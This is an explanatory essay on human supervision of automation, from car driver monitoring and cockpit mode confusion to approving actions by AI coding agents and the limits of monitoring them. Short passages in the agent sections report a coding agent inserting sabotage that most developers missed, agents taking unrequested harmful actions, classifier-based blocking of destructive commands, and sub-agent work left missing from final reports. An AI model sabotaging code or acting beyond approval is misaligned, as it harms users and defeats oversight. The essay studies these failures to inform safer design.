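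Crash investigations suggest that many drivers need such a check. In April 2024, NHTSA closed an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system, and reported 59 crashes in which an attentive driver could have seen the hazard for at least five seconds. In 19, the hazard was visible for ten seconds or more. Most drivers in the crashes NHTSA analysed braked or steered too late or not at all. Five seconds is nearly twice Zhang's mean takeover time, so many of these drivers could probably have avoided the crash or slowed down if they had been watching. The agency judged that Tesla did too little to keep drivers engaged, given how freely they could use Autopilot.

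Drivers can watch the road and still fail to intervene. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Trent Victor and colleagues had people supervise a very reliable automated car on a test track for 30 minutes. Then the car ahead moved aside to reveal a stationary car or a bag in the lane, and the automation did not respond. The researchers had told drivers about the system's limits, and reminders had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers hit the object while looking at it, apparently because they expected the car to deal with it. A camera monitoring their eyes would not have raised an alarm. This is a more serious version of what Endsley and Kiris found, since the drivers saw the object but did not understand that they had to act.

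An investigation of Ford's BlueCruise shows how drivers can form such an expectation. BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on approved highways and uses a camera to check that they are looking ahead. NHTSA moved its investigation to a more advanced stage in January 2025, after two fatal crashes in which cars using the system hit stationary vehicles at night. It reported that the system is designed not to respond to stationary objects detected when the car is travelling at 62 mph or above, to avoid braking for things that aren't there. Such a threshold is an ordinary choice that reduces false alarms but increases misses. But a driver who has seen the car slow for moving traffic hundreds of times has no reason to guess that it will treat a stopped car differently. Two crashes can't show how often drivers make this mistake, or whether eye monitoring prevents more crashes than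 it misses.

A takeover request tells the driver that he has to act, but the automation can only issue one if it predicts that it is about to fail. When the cause is on a map, such as the end of the motorway, it can give a minute's notice or more. To give ten seconds' notice of an obstacle at 120 km/h, it has to recognise it from 333 metres away, and if it misses it, it makes no request. The earlier a system has to predict trouble, the more often it will be wrong, and drivers who get many needless requests may respond to them more slowly, as people do with other false alarms.

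At Level 3, the driver may read or watch a film, and only the car's request to take over brings his attention back to driving. Carmakers should therefore limit these systems to conditions in which the car can either give him enough time to take over or stop safely by itself. At Level 2, the driver has to catch whatever the system misses. Eye monitoring is worth having there because it addresses the inattention behind many crashes, and does so better than a sensor in the wheel. It helps much less when the driver is watching the road but waiting for the car to brake. A longer following distance would help that driver more than another reminder. In the example above, a three-second gap would have let him stop with about ten metres to spare.

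## Automation with many modes

A driver switches cruise control on or off, but a flight management system has many modes, and pilots seldom turn them all off to fly by hand. A mode is a setting in which automation follows one set of rules and responds to a given input in one way. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, count at least five ways to change an airliner's altitude. For example, the pilot can program the whole route, including climbs and descents, or dial a single altitude into a panel and have the aircraft go there.

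The aircraft also changes some modes by itself when it reaches a target altitude, and sometimes to stay within safe limits. If a Boeing 737-300 pilot commands a climb so steep that the aircraft would become too slow, the automation abandons the commanded rate and switches to a mode that protects the airspeed. Sarter and Woods found that pilots had trouble mostly when moving between automatic modes, not when going from automatic to manual flight. These transitions are most common in climb and descent, when pilots are already busy.

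Mode confusion is a wrong belief about which mode the automation is in or what it will do next. A mode error is an action that suits one mode but is taken in another. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter of *Behind Human Error*, describes mode error as a joint breakdown because it requires both a user who has lost track of the mode and a machine that interprets the same input differently in different modes. On one airliner that Sarter and Woods describe, pilots entered either a rate or an angle of descent through the same display, where 2,500 feet per minute looked almost the same as 2.5 degrees. At 140 knots, a 2.5-degree descent loses only about 620 feet per minute, so a pilot who intended that angle but entered it as a rate could descend about four times too fast. Mode confusion can also do harm without any wrong input, if the aircraft changes modes and the pilot doesn't realise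 he needs to step in.

### Studies of airline pilots

Sarter and Woods sent a questionnaire to 887 Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline, and 135 (15%) replied. Of these, 45% agreed that the flight management system still had modes and features they didn't understand. Among pilots who had never flown another computerised cockpit, 54% agreed, compared with 11% of the 19 who had. Pilots who had had trouble with the system were probably more likely to reply, so these percentages may be too high for the whole airline.

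The largest group of incidents that pilots described concerned automatic climbs and descents, and another 28 reports concerned mode changes that the pilots had not commanded. In one incident, air traffic control told a crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000. The crew complied but left 31,000 in the computer as the cruising altitude. The aircraft then stayed level when it should have begun its descent, and its speed fell from 280 to 190 knots before the crew worked out why. Once they started the descent, the computer flew the aircraft down at 6,000 feet per minute to regain the planned path, which caused an alert at air traffic control.

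Sarter and Woods then had 20 pilots fly a simulated hour-long trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen averaged about 1,000 hours in computerised cockpits, and six were finishing their training. Few had difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route, but most had trouble with rarer situations.

Before take-off, the researchers asked the pilots how they would abandon the take-off at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, a pilot who pulls the thrust levers back must also disconnect the autothrottle, which controls engine power, or it will push them forward again. Sixteen of the 20 pilots left this step out. One of the four who included it thought it was standard procedure and didn't know the reason for it.

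Later, the researchers asked how the pilots would leave the automatic approach mode if air traffic control suddenly told them to turn away from other traffic. Seven knew no way to do it, and another seven suggested some methods that would work and some that wouldn't. Six expected to cancel the mode by pressing the approach button again, but that doesn't work.

Experienced pilots did better than trainees on some tasks. For example, five of the six trainees entered a new target at least once without activating a mode to pursue it, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. On most of the other tasks, experience made no major difference.

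The study is limited because pilots described an abandoned take-off instead of performing one, and some said afterwards that they would have held the levers back by hand. Nobody flew a simpler system for comparison, so the study can't show how many of the errors came from having so many modes. It does show that years of routine flying can leave pilots unaware of gaps in their knowledge. One comment after the flight was "I never knew that I did not know this." The aircraft in these studies are now old, but Barshi writes in a more recent article that aviation still struggles with automation that surprises the people supervising it.

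### Asiana Airlines Flight 214

On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 struck a seawall while landing at San Francisco. Three of the 307 people aboard died. The official NTSB report, *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014), attributes the accident partly to a mode change that the crew missed.

Five nautical miles from the runway, the aircraft was well above its proper path. To descend faster, the pilot flying selected "flight level change", a mode that takes the aircraft to the altitude set on the panel. The crew had set 3,000 feet, the altitude they would need if they abandoned the landing. The aircraft was already below that, so it began to climb. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers to idle, which put the autothrottle into a mode called HOLD. As the NTSB explains, the autothrottle does not control airspeed in this mode. He then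 lowered the nose to descend. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change to HOLD, and the aircraft became too low and too slow.

After switching off the autopilot, the pilot was steering by hand but still meant the automation to control speed, so he was not in full manual control. The modes also depended on each other in ways that were hard to see. Flight directors show pilots how to steer, but according to AIN's *Asiana 214*, turning both off at the same moment would have reset the autothrottle and let it control the speed again.

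The NTSB's probable cause included the unintended loss of automatic speed control, the badly managed descent, poor monitoring of airspeed and a late decision to abandon the landing. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that the NTSB also found that a mode error was more likely because the systems were complex and Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training described them inadequately. The pilots might have prevented the crash if they had known the modes better, but they might also have prevented it by watching the airspeed, which didn't require understanding HOLD.

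### Comparing the machine's states with the driver's beliefs

Designers can search for such mismatches before anyone uses the machine. The method that Degani and Heymann, in *Formal Verification of Human-Automation Interaction*, developed compares a model of the machine with a model of what its user believes. Lee and Seppelt apply this kind of analysis to adaptive cruise control, which can be off, in standby or active. It changes state as follows:

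- From off to standby when the driver presses On.
- From standby to active when the driver presses Set or Resume.
- From active to standby when the driver brakes, when the system would have to brake harder than 0.2 g, or when the car slows below 20 mph.
- To off when the driver presses Off or the system detects a fault.

(Lee and Seppelt give the speed limit as 20 mph in one diagram and 25 mph in another. This example uses 20, and the choice does not affect the analysis.)

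The driver's model has the same three states but fewer transitions, because he doesn't know about the changes the system makes by itself. He may also believe that braking turns the system off, when braking only puts it in standby.

The analyst then pairs the system's state with the driver's belief about it and tracks both through each event. At the start, the system is off and the driver believes it is off. He presses On and then Set, and both models move to standby and then to active. The car ahead then brakes, and matching it would take more than 0.2 g, about a quarter of the braking in a hard stop. The system goes into standby without a clear signal, but the driver still believes it is active, so the two models no longer match.

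Three states in each model make nine possible pairs, of which three agree and six disagree. Lee and Seppelt identify three of the six as errors that can occur:

| Driver believes | System is | How it can happen | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Standby | The system reaches its braking or speed limit | The driver waits for the car to brake, and it doesn't |
| Off | Standby | The driver brakes and thinks this has turned the system off | He presses Resume by accident, and the car speeds up |
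| Standby | Off | The system detects a fault while in standby | He presses Resume, and nothing happens |

A fault while the system is controlling the car could produce another dangerous pair, in which the driver believes the system is active but it is off. Lee and Seppelt do not list this pair.

A signal can remove an error pair. Suppose the car chimes whenever the system reaches a limit and goes into standby. If the driver knows what the chime means, his belief changes from "active" to "standby" when the system does, so the first pair in the table no longer occurs. If nobody has told him what it means, his model has no transition for the chime, and he can only guess. Degani and Heymann's method therefore also checks that the user's model has a matching transition for every change the user can perceive.

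If faults used the same chime, the driver would know that the system had stopped controlling the car, but not whether it was in standby or off. Degani and Heymann call an event masked when the user can't distinguish it from another. The designer could use two different sounds, or display the new state along with the chime.

The method finds mismatches that can happen, but it doesn't estimate how often they will. It also assumes the driver notices every signal, although a busy driver may miss a light or a chime more easily than a vibration. Even a driver who notices the signal needs time to take over.

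The results also depend on which states the analyst includes. When adaptive cruise control is active, it may be holding a set speed or following another car. Suppose a driver sets 70 mph, follows a lorry at 50 for half an hour and forgets the setting. When the lorry turns off, his car accelerates and surprises him. An analysis with a single "active" state would miss this problem, because the driver was right that the system was active. More detailed states would reveal it but also produce many harmless mismatches. To filter these out, Degani and Heymann count a mismatch as an error only if it matters for the user's task.

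### Fewer modes, familiar rules and better training

The simplest remedy is to have fewer modes. An operator can mistake one mode for another in six ways if there are three modes and in 90 ways if there are ten, although some of these mistakes may never occur. Sarter and Woods recommend reducing the number and complexity of modes, but recognise that manufacturers have reasons to add them. Customers want different features, and the most precise or economical way to fly varies with the circumstances.

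Experienced pilots use this variety. In Sarter and Woods's study, 93% of the experienced group preferred a simple panel mode for joining a radio course at low altitude, which takes less typing and less time looking down. For an unplanned descent from 29,000 feet, 79% preferred to reprogram the computer, because they had time and wanted to avoid switching between modes. Pilots would have more to do near the ground without the panel mode, and would have to manage more of the descent themselves without the programmed mode. A better candidate for removal is a rarely used feature, such as the one for reaching a point at a required time, which pilots said was not critical.

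Designers can sometimes remove one way of activating a mode and keep the mode itself. Sarter and Woods describe a crash at Bangalore in which the pilot unintentionally activated "open descent", a mode that idles the engines and ignores programmed altitude limits. There were at least three ways to activate it, and the pilot apparently did so by selecting a lower altitude when the aircraft was already close to its previous target. Removing that option would have left pilots two deliberate ways to activate the mode.

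According to the FAA standard, experts cope with poorly designed automation by using only some of its functions, especially when they are busy. This keeps them from choosing a mode they don't understand, but the machine can still enter such a mode by itself.

Another remedy is to keep the automation's capabilities but make its rules match what operators expect. Lee and Seppelt describe an adaptive cruise control by Goodrich and Boer (2003) that uses two quantities drivers can perceive. Time headway is the distance to the car ahead divided by the driver's own speed. Inverse time-to-collision is the speed at which the gap is closing divided by the distance. A driver travelling at 30 metres per second, 60 metres behind another car, has a headway of two seconds whatever the other car's speed. The inverse time-to-collision is 0.05 per second if the other car is travelling at 27 metres per second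 and 0.25 if it is travelling at 15.

Goodrich and Boer used these quantities to separate routine adjustments of speed and distance from the braking that avoids a collision. Dividing them this way should make it easier for a driver to recognise when he has to brake himself, because he can see a gap closing quickly but not that the system is about to need more than 0.2 g. Lee and Seppelt think this approach may be quite effective for adaptive cruise control, but they cite no measurements of how many errors it prevents.

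Matching expectations also has drawbacks. Drivers may have different mental models, and some of their beliefs may be wrong. An algorithm that everyone understands may also control the car less smoothly or efficiently than a more complex one. Letting pilots cancel the approach mode by pressing its button a second time would match what six of the 20 pilots expected, but an accidental press could then end an automatic approach close to the ground.

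Training can help with the modes that remain. The courses that Sarter and Woods observed taught "recipes" for standard tasks, which pilots learned quickly. Some pilots could describe how the automation worked but failed to use that knowledge when a problem arose. Sarter and Woods therefore recommend that pilots practise transitions between modes in realistic scenarios, and continue after they qualify, because many difficult situations are too rare in normal service to learn from. They did not test such a programme. Pilots can't practise every combination of modes, but an airline could use the paired-state method to choose scenarios, starting with the mismatches that would be most dangerous and least visible on the cockpit displays.

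## Automation that carries out delegated tasks, singly and in numbers

A person who delegates a task states a goal and lets the machine choose the steps, whereas a pilot who selects a mode decides which rules the aircraft will follow. Someone who asks an AI coding agent to repair a web page, for example, doesn't tell it which files to open or which commands to run. Most of the person's work is explaining the goal at the start and judging the result at the end. In between, they may have to approve steps, answer questions or stop the agent.

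### From tool to agent

Lee and Seppelt describe this as a change from a tool, which the operator uses to act on the world, to an agent, which acts as an intermediary. They expect the operator and the agent to have trouble understanding each other. Instructing an agent to do even a simple task can take a lot of effort. An agent that infers what the operator wants saves some of this effort but can surprise an operator who has a poor mental model of it. When the agent has finished, the operator still has to make sense of what it did. Lee and Seppelt concluded in 2009 that agents were most useful for simple, repetitive work in which failure has only minor consequences.

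People now give AI agents much more varied work, but they still often have to correct them. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which open-source developers used coding agents. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns (a turn is one request and the agent's response). In another 45.7%, they corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure. Only 59% of the code that agents wrote remained in the versions users saved, though people also discard code that works. The developers had chosen to publish their logs, so they may not be typical. Even so, instructing an agent seems to be more like having a conversation than giving a single order.

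The agents in these sessions rarely asked for clarification. A question interrupts the user, but a wrong guess can take time to undo. If answering a question takes two minutes and undoing a wrong guess takes 30, the agent should ask whenever it has more than a one in 15 chance of guessing wrong. This calculation requires the agent to estimate that chance, and an agent that has misunderstood a request may estimate it as close to zero.

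### Delegation by plays

In 2007 Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman described a way to make instructions shorter without making them vaguer. They compared the operator to a sports captain who calls a play by name and leaves the details to players who already know the plan. An operator of several drones might call "search this area" and let the automation choose the aircraft and routes. If the operator knows that one valley is dangerous, he can call the same play and add that no drone may enter it. If he has more time or less trust in the automation, he can set each route himself.

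The operator decides how much to delegate each time, instead of working at a level of automation that the designer fixed in advance. This requires the operator and the automation to share a model of the task that breaks each goal into smaller steps and lists the permitted ways of doing them. The automation can then check whether the operator's instructions are feasible and plan whatever they leave open.

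Parasuraman, Miller and colleagues tested a simple version in 2005 with a simulated game of capture the flag, in which people supervised up to eight robots. People did better when they could both call plays and steer robots individually than when they could do only one. But this flexibility adds work, because people must decide how much to delegate. Designers also have to write the plays beforehand, so an unanticipated emergency may not fit any of them.

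An AI agent accepts requests in ordinary language, so it needs no playbook. But a request can be ambiguous, unlike a play, which has a fixed meaning. Some agents reduce the risk of misunderstanding by presenting a plan before they begin. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes how Devin, a coding agent, asks the user to review its plan and later its proposed changes to the code. Reviewing the plan lets the user correct a misunderstanding before the agent acts on it.

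### The user's role

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, classify agents by what the user does. They illustrate their five levels with a request for research on how generative AI has affected the US economy:

| Level | User's role | What happens | How the user can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and leads the research, and the agent suggests searches and summarises reports | The user has full control |
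| 2 | Collaborator | The user and agent agree on a plan and divide the work | The user can edit the plan or take over the agent's part |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads the work and asks which topics to explore further | The user can comment, pause the agent and request changes, but may not be able to take over |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it needs a password, cannot continue or is about to do something consequential | The user can approve or reject |
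| 5 | Observer | The agent delivers a finished report | The user can read a log and switch the agent off |

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design choice, separate from capability. Their example agent has the same model and tools at every level of autonomy. A company could therefore build a very capable agent that consults its user often, or let a weak one work alone on a simple, well-defined task.

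The roles describe the user's work better than a scale of machine capability would, but people don't find them easy to apply. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, tried them in a questionnaire for developers. Pilot participants found the options hard to interpret, so the researchers replaced them with a scale from close supervision to independent work. The role names can also mean different things in other schemes. Feng and colleagues use "consultant" for the person, but in an earlier scale by Morris and colleagues, described in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), the consultant is the AI, which advises when a person asks.

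An agent's level can also be a poor guide to its risk. Feng and colleagues point out that if a Level 4 agent can do something dangerous after a simple approval, it may be about as risky as a Level 5 agent. Much therefore depends on how carefully people review requests before approving them.

### What people catch under consent and exception

The phrase "human in the loop" can cover both management by consent and management by exception, in which the agent acts unless somebody stops it. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) consider the phrase misleading partly for this reason.

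Under consent, nothing happens without the person's agreement, which seems safer, but a coding agent may ask for approval dozens or hundreds of times a day, mostly for harmless commands. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This doesn't prove that they are careless, since they should approve nearly all requests if almost all are safe.

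Anthropic therefore commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who used the agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The company compared the testers with its "auto mode", in which a second program, a classifier, checks each action and blocks those that seem destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. It blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Auto mode is closer to management by exception, because the agent proceeds unless something stops it, but a program does most of the blocking. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user.

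The testers would have added little as a backup to the classifier. They rejected only 6 of the 116 commands it let through. At their rate across all the commands, they would have rejected about 16. The commands the classifier missed may have been harder for people to recognise too, although six is a small number to base this on.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, and the testers had less to lose than developers working on their own code. The comparison also counts only dangerous commands, so it leaves out how often the classifier blocked harmless ones. But the drop from 17% to 5% fits what researchers have long found about repeated warnings, and the gap between 13.6% and 89% is so large that low stakes alone probably don't explain it. The experiment doesn't show how much people would catch under exception without a classifier, when they have to notice trouble with no request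 to prompt them.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the experiment's, because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

In Wu and colleagues' survey of 203 developers, 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code still often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Code review won't catch every harmful action, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished code. Developers who knew of security incidents approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't, perhaps because heavy users hear of more incidents and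 see more approval requests. The sample wasn't representative, and respondents may have misjudged their own habits.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 incident reports and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request for approval was uninformative, so even a careful user might not have been able to tell what they were approving. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any instructions.

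With experience, many users move from approving actions in advance towards letting the agent act unless they intervene. According to a summary on jc-aiwiki of an earlier Anthropic study, new users let Claude Code act without approval in about 20% of sessions, and very experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have learned when to step in, or they may just have more to interrupt when the agent doesn't stop to ask.

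Consent may be more useful when an agent asks for it less often and about more important decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. The difference suggests that people read the plans, though they may reject a plan because it is unwelcome rather than dangerous. An agent can also work freely inside a sandbox, a restricted area, and ask for approval only when it needs to go outside. The software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) judged requests by their scope and setting as well as their type, and some wanted agents to stay within a particular folder. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* warns that somebody has to configure a sandbox for each new capability.

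Management by exception suits actions that the user can undo, because people often notice a mistake only after it happens. A developer can restore an earlier version of a file, but can't make a password secret again after the agent has published it. When Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade developers to give agents more autonomy, more than half of the answers were that agents should be bounded, observable or reversible, as well as reliable.

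### How many machines one person can serve

If a machine can work alone for a while, its operator can use that time to supervise other machines. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, who studied teams of robots, used "fan-out" for the number of machines one person can serve. Fan-out depends on neglect time, which is how long a machine performs acceptably without attention, and interaction time, which is how long the operator needs to get it ready to work alone again.

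Suppose a robot can explore a building for 120 seconds before it needs a new instruction, and giving the instruction takes 20 seconds. While the robot works, the operator can serve 120 ÷ 20 = 6 others. Counting the original robot, the total is seven:

Fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

This is an upper limit because an operator with seven such robots is always busy, finishing with the seventh just as the first stops.

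Mary Cummings and colleagues later added waiting time to the calculation. Suppose the operator takes 20 seconds to notice that a robot has stopped and to remember what it was doing. Each interaction then takes 40 seconds instead of 20, and fan-out falls from 7 to 120 ÷ 40 + 1 = 4, even though the robots are just as capable as before. A display that shows which robot needs help, and why, could therefore raise fan-out as much as a better robot would.

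Machines also wait when several need help at once. If the seven robots' working and interaction times vary randomly, following exponential distributions with the same averages, a robot that stops will wait about 32 seconds on average for the operator. About five of the seven will be working at any moment, instead of the six that a perfect schedule would allow. This delay is acceptable for a robot standing in a corridor but not for a drone running out of fuel.

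The formula also assumes that all the machines are alike. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) had 18 people monitor a simulated ground vehicle and a simulated drone. The researchers reported lower situation awareness and higher workload with the drone, for which hazards could come from 14 positions at three heights, compared with eight positions on one level for the ground vehicle. They didn't measure fan-out, and participants monitored only one vehicle at a time. Still, an operator may not be able to manage as many drones as ground vehicles.

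### Several coding agents at once

A developer with several coding agents is in much the same position as the operator with several robots. In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers who regularly ran several agents at once. Eight of them usually ran three, and most started another agent to avoid sitting idle while the first worked. The fan-out formula gives three agents if each works alone for ten minutes and the developer then needs five minutes to check its work and give the next instruction.

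Short tasks leave little time for a second agent. According to the summary on jc-aiwiki, the median turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds. If reading the result and replying takes 30 seconds, fan-out is 2.5. If the developer also needs 30 seconds to remember what the agent was doing, fan-out falls to 1.75, which isn't enough for two agents. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) calls such pauses micro-waits and tests a tool that gives people a reason to stay with the agent while it works. Among other things, it recommends helping people who run several agents concentrate on one or two.

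The formula gives a fan-out below two when checking an agent's work takes longer than the agent took to do it. Long and colleagues cite estimates that coding agents write 140 to 200 lines of meaningful code a minute, while a focused person reads 20 to 40. If an agent writes 160 lines a minute for five minutes, it produces 800 lines, which a developer reading 32 lines a minute needs 25 minutes to check. Fan-out is then 5 ÷ 25 + 1 = 1.2, so a second agent would mostly wait for the developer or add to the unread code.

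Making the agent faster lowers fan-out. If it writes the same 800 lines in half the time, its neglect time is halved and fan-out falls to 1.1, although the developer has lost nothing. A long neglect time means that a robot patrolling a building needs little help, but it may only mean that an agent with a fixed task is slow. In this example, the developer can check only 32 lines a minute, which limits useful output however many agents are running.

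The developer can also raise fan-out by checking less. If he skims the 800 lines in one minute, the formula gives six agents instead of 1.2. The formula treats interaction time as fixed by the task, but here it depends on how carefully he reads. He can miss a lot by skimming. Long and colleagues cite an experiment in which 94% of more than 100 developers failed to detect sabotage that an agent had inserted. When a monitor explicitly warned them, 56% still accepted the malicious code.

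Better checks can shorten interaction time without this loss. Automated tests can check in seconds whether a program gives the right answers in chosen cases, and the old formula works better when developers can use them. But tests cover only the cases somebody thought to test, and if the agent wrote them, the developer has to check the tests too.

Neglect time is also harder to know for an AI agent than for a robot that stops when it needs help. An agent that has misunderstood its task may keep working, and about one in a thousand of the turns that Baumann and colleagues recorded lasted almost an hour or longer. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that, over the previous six months,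 a person had to intervene at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours. The four to eight hours are how long a person would take, so they can't serve as the agent's neglect time. The figure also leaves out any tasks that failed because nobody intervened.

Letting a program handle most approvals reduces interruptions. Cursor, which makes a code editor with AI agents, says that about 7% of chats in its automatic review mode interrupt the user at least once. Writing for Anthropic, Vorwerck (2026) argues in *Running auto mode in production* that reviewing every command becomes the bottleneck once sessions run for hours or in parallel. Both companies sell such tools. Developers who no longer review every command still have to check the finished work.

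Coding agents also depend on each other more than the formula assumes. Two of them may edit the same file, or one may need a part that another hasn't finished. Long and colleagues built a tool that plans the order of tasks, records each agent's work and shows which agent needs attention. In an experiment with 16 developers, those using the tool completed 63% more tasks in a given time and supervised one more agent at their busiest. The tool didn't significantly improve their sense of control or their success in redirecting agents; a developer who knows that an agent needs attention must still work out what is wrong with its code.

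### Swarms

An operator with hundreds of machines can't attend to each one, even briefly. In a swarm, many simple machines follow their own rules, and useful group behaviour emerges from their interactions. Honeybees find and exploit food this way without a central controller. Lee and Seppelt suggest using swarms to explore planets, clear land mines and search large collections of data.

The operator of a swarm has only indirect control, which Lee and Seppelt call hortatory control. He adjusts settings that affect the whole group and watches how the group responds. These settings could include how strongly each machine follows others that have succeeded, how much its path varies at random, and how much it follows traces the group has left, as ants follow scent trails.

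Suppose 200 small robots are searching a collapsed building for survivors. Making their movement more random will spread them out, so they are less likely to miss a room. Making them more likely to follow successful robots will bring help to a known survivor sooner, but may leave other rooms unsearched. The operator has to choose between these settings without knowing where the remaining survivors are, and a change may take several minutes to show its effect.

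Fan-out doesn't apply to robot swarms, because the operator doesn't attend to the robots one by one. Adding a hundred more robots may not add any work, as long as the operator can still understand what the group is doing. Deciding when to intervene is harder, since one robot going the wrong way may be part of a good search. Lee and Seppelt call for research on what displays and controls operators would need, and on which swarm behaviours people can understand.

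### Networks of operators and automation

Automation can also connect people who don't share a supervisor or even a goal. In a supply chain, shops, wholesalers and manufacturers each make their own decisions, often with software that forecasts demand. Small changes in what customers buy can cause much larger swings in orders further up the chain, which is known as the bullwhip effect.

Suppose a shop, a wholesaler and a manufacturer each keep one week's demand in stock, and customers have been buying 100 boxes a week. One week they buy 110. The shop orders 120 boxes, 110 to replace what it sold and 10 to raise its stock. Following the same rule, the wholesaler orders 140 and the manufacturer makes 180. The next week customers buy 110 again, so the shop orders 110, the wholesaler cuts its order to 100, and the manufacturer makes only 60. Each company has followed a reasonable rule, but a 10%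 rise in sales has caused production to jump by 80% and then fall by two thirds.

Forecasting software can reduce these swings if the companies trust it and share information. But companies can mistake its failures for bad faith. If a supplier's software wrongly cuts a delivery, the retailer may think the supplier is favouring another customer and retaliate. Lee and Seppelt describe how such conflicts can escalate, citing an alliance in which Office Max sued the logistics company Ryder for $21.4 million and Ryder countersued for $75 million. They don't claim that automation caused that dispute.

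Lee and Seppelt also describe a computer simulation by Gao and Lee (2006) of two manufacturers supplying one retailer, which used a model of human decision-making to represent the operators. When the simulated operators shared information about how well their automation was performing, they relied on it more appropriately, which prevented some actions that would have seemed competitive. When they shared how much they were relying on the automation, they interpreted each other's behaviour more charitably and stayed willing to cooperate after an occasional competitive act. Sharing both kinds of information improved cooperation more than sharing either alone. These results depend on the model's assumptions about how people develop trust, and Lee and Seppelt say experiments with people should test them.

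AI agents now delegate tasks to other agents, and did so at least once in 48% of the Claude Code sessions that Baumann and colleagues studied. The main agent then has some of the same supervisory work as a person, and can do it badly. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) describes main agents that started too many sub-agents, failed to monitor them, or planned to collect their results after the deadline, when the work would already have been stopped. A user who sees only the main agent's final report may not learn that part of the work is missing.

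## Whether more automation makes failures worse

Researchers often expect a higher degree of automation (DOA), meaning a later stage or a higher level, to help people more while the automation works and leave them worse off when it fails. Christopher Wickens called this the lumberjack effect, because the taller a tree is, the harder it falls. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), give the example of a program that helps surgeons keep their bearings during an operation. Surgeons using a more automated version should be faster and more accurate than those using a less automated one while the program works, but do worse when it fails. If this is right, a designer has to give up some everyday benefit to make failures less harmful.

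### A meta-analysis of 18 experiments

Wickens and Onnasch had tested the prediction in 2014, with two colleagues, in a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Few of the experiments reported how large their effects were, so the meta-analysis used only the order of the results. The researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and again by result, and treated two results as tied unless the difference between them was statistically significant. They calculated Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the two rankings agree completely, −1 if they are opposite, and 0 if they tend neither to agree nor to disagree.

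Suppose people take over equally well after using a low or a medium degree of automation, but significantly worse after a high one. Of the three pairs of conditions, two show worse performance with more automation and one is tied. Adjusted for the tie, tau is −2 ÷ √(3 × 2), or −0.82. If an experiment has only two conditions, any significant difference gives a tau of 1 or −1, whether the difference is half a second or ten minutes.

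The meta-analysis distinguished routine performance (how well person and machine do together while the automation works) from return-to-manual performance (how well the person does the task after the automation breaks down). In the table, t measures the average tau relative to the scatter among the experiments. In the paper, an average counts as different from zero if t is further from zero than the critical value.

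| Outcome as degree of automation rises | Experiments | Average tau | t | Critical value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | 0.51 | 4.03 | 1.34 |
| Return-to-manual performance | 9 | −0.34 | −2.18 | −1.40 |
| Routine performance on a second task | 8 | 0.29 | 2.02 | 1.42 |
| Operators' own ratings of workload | 12 | −0.24 | −1.28 | −1.36 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | −1.81 | −1.37 |

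The firmest result is that more automation improves routine performance, with a positive tau in 12 of the 16 experiments. Performance after operators returned to manual control got worse with more automation in five of nine experiments.

The abstract lists lower workload among the findings, but the workload result doesn't reach the paper's own critical value. The paper gives the p-value as .056, but a t of −1.28 from 12 experiments corresponds to about .11. The critical values are also lenient, allowing a 10% chance of a false positive in each test. By the more usual 5% standard, the situation awareness result is borderline. That result also combines direct tests of what people knew with errors, such as following wrong advice, that the researchers counted as signs of lost awareness.

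### The boundary between analysis and action selection

The meta-analysis also claimed that failures become much more harmful once automation goes from analysing information to selecting actions. In the six experiments that compared systems on either side of this boundary, the reported average tau was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for return-to-manual performance. The proposed explanation is that people who choose actions themselves stay aware of the situation and so are better prepared to take over.

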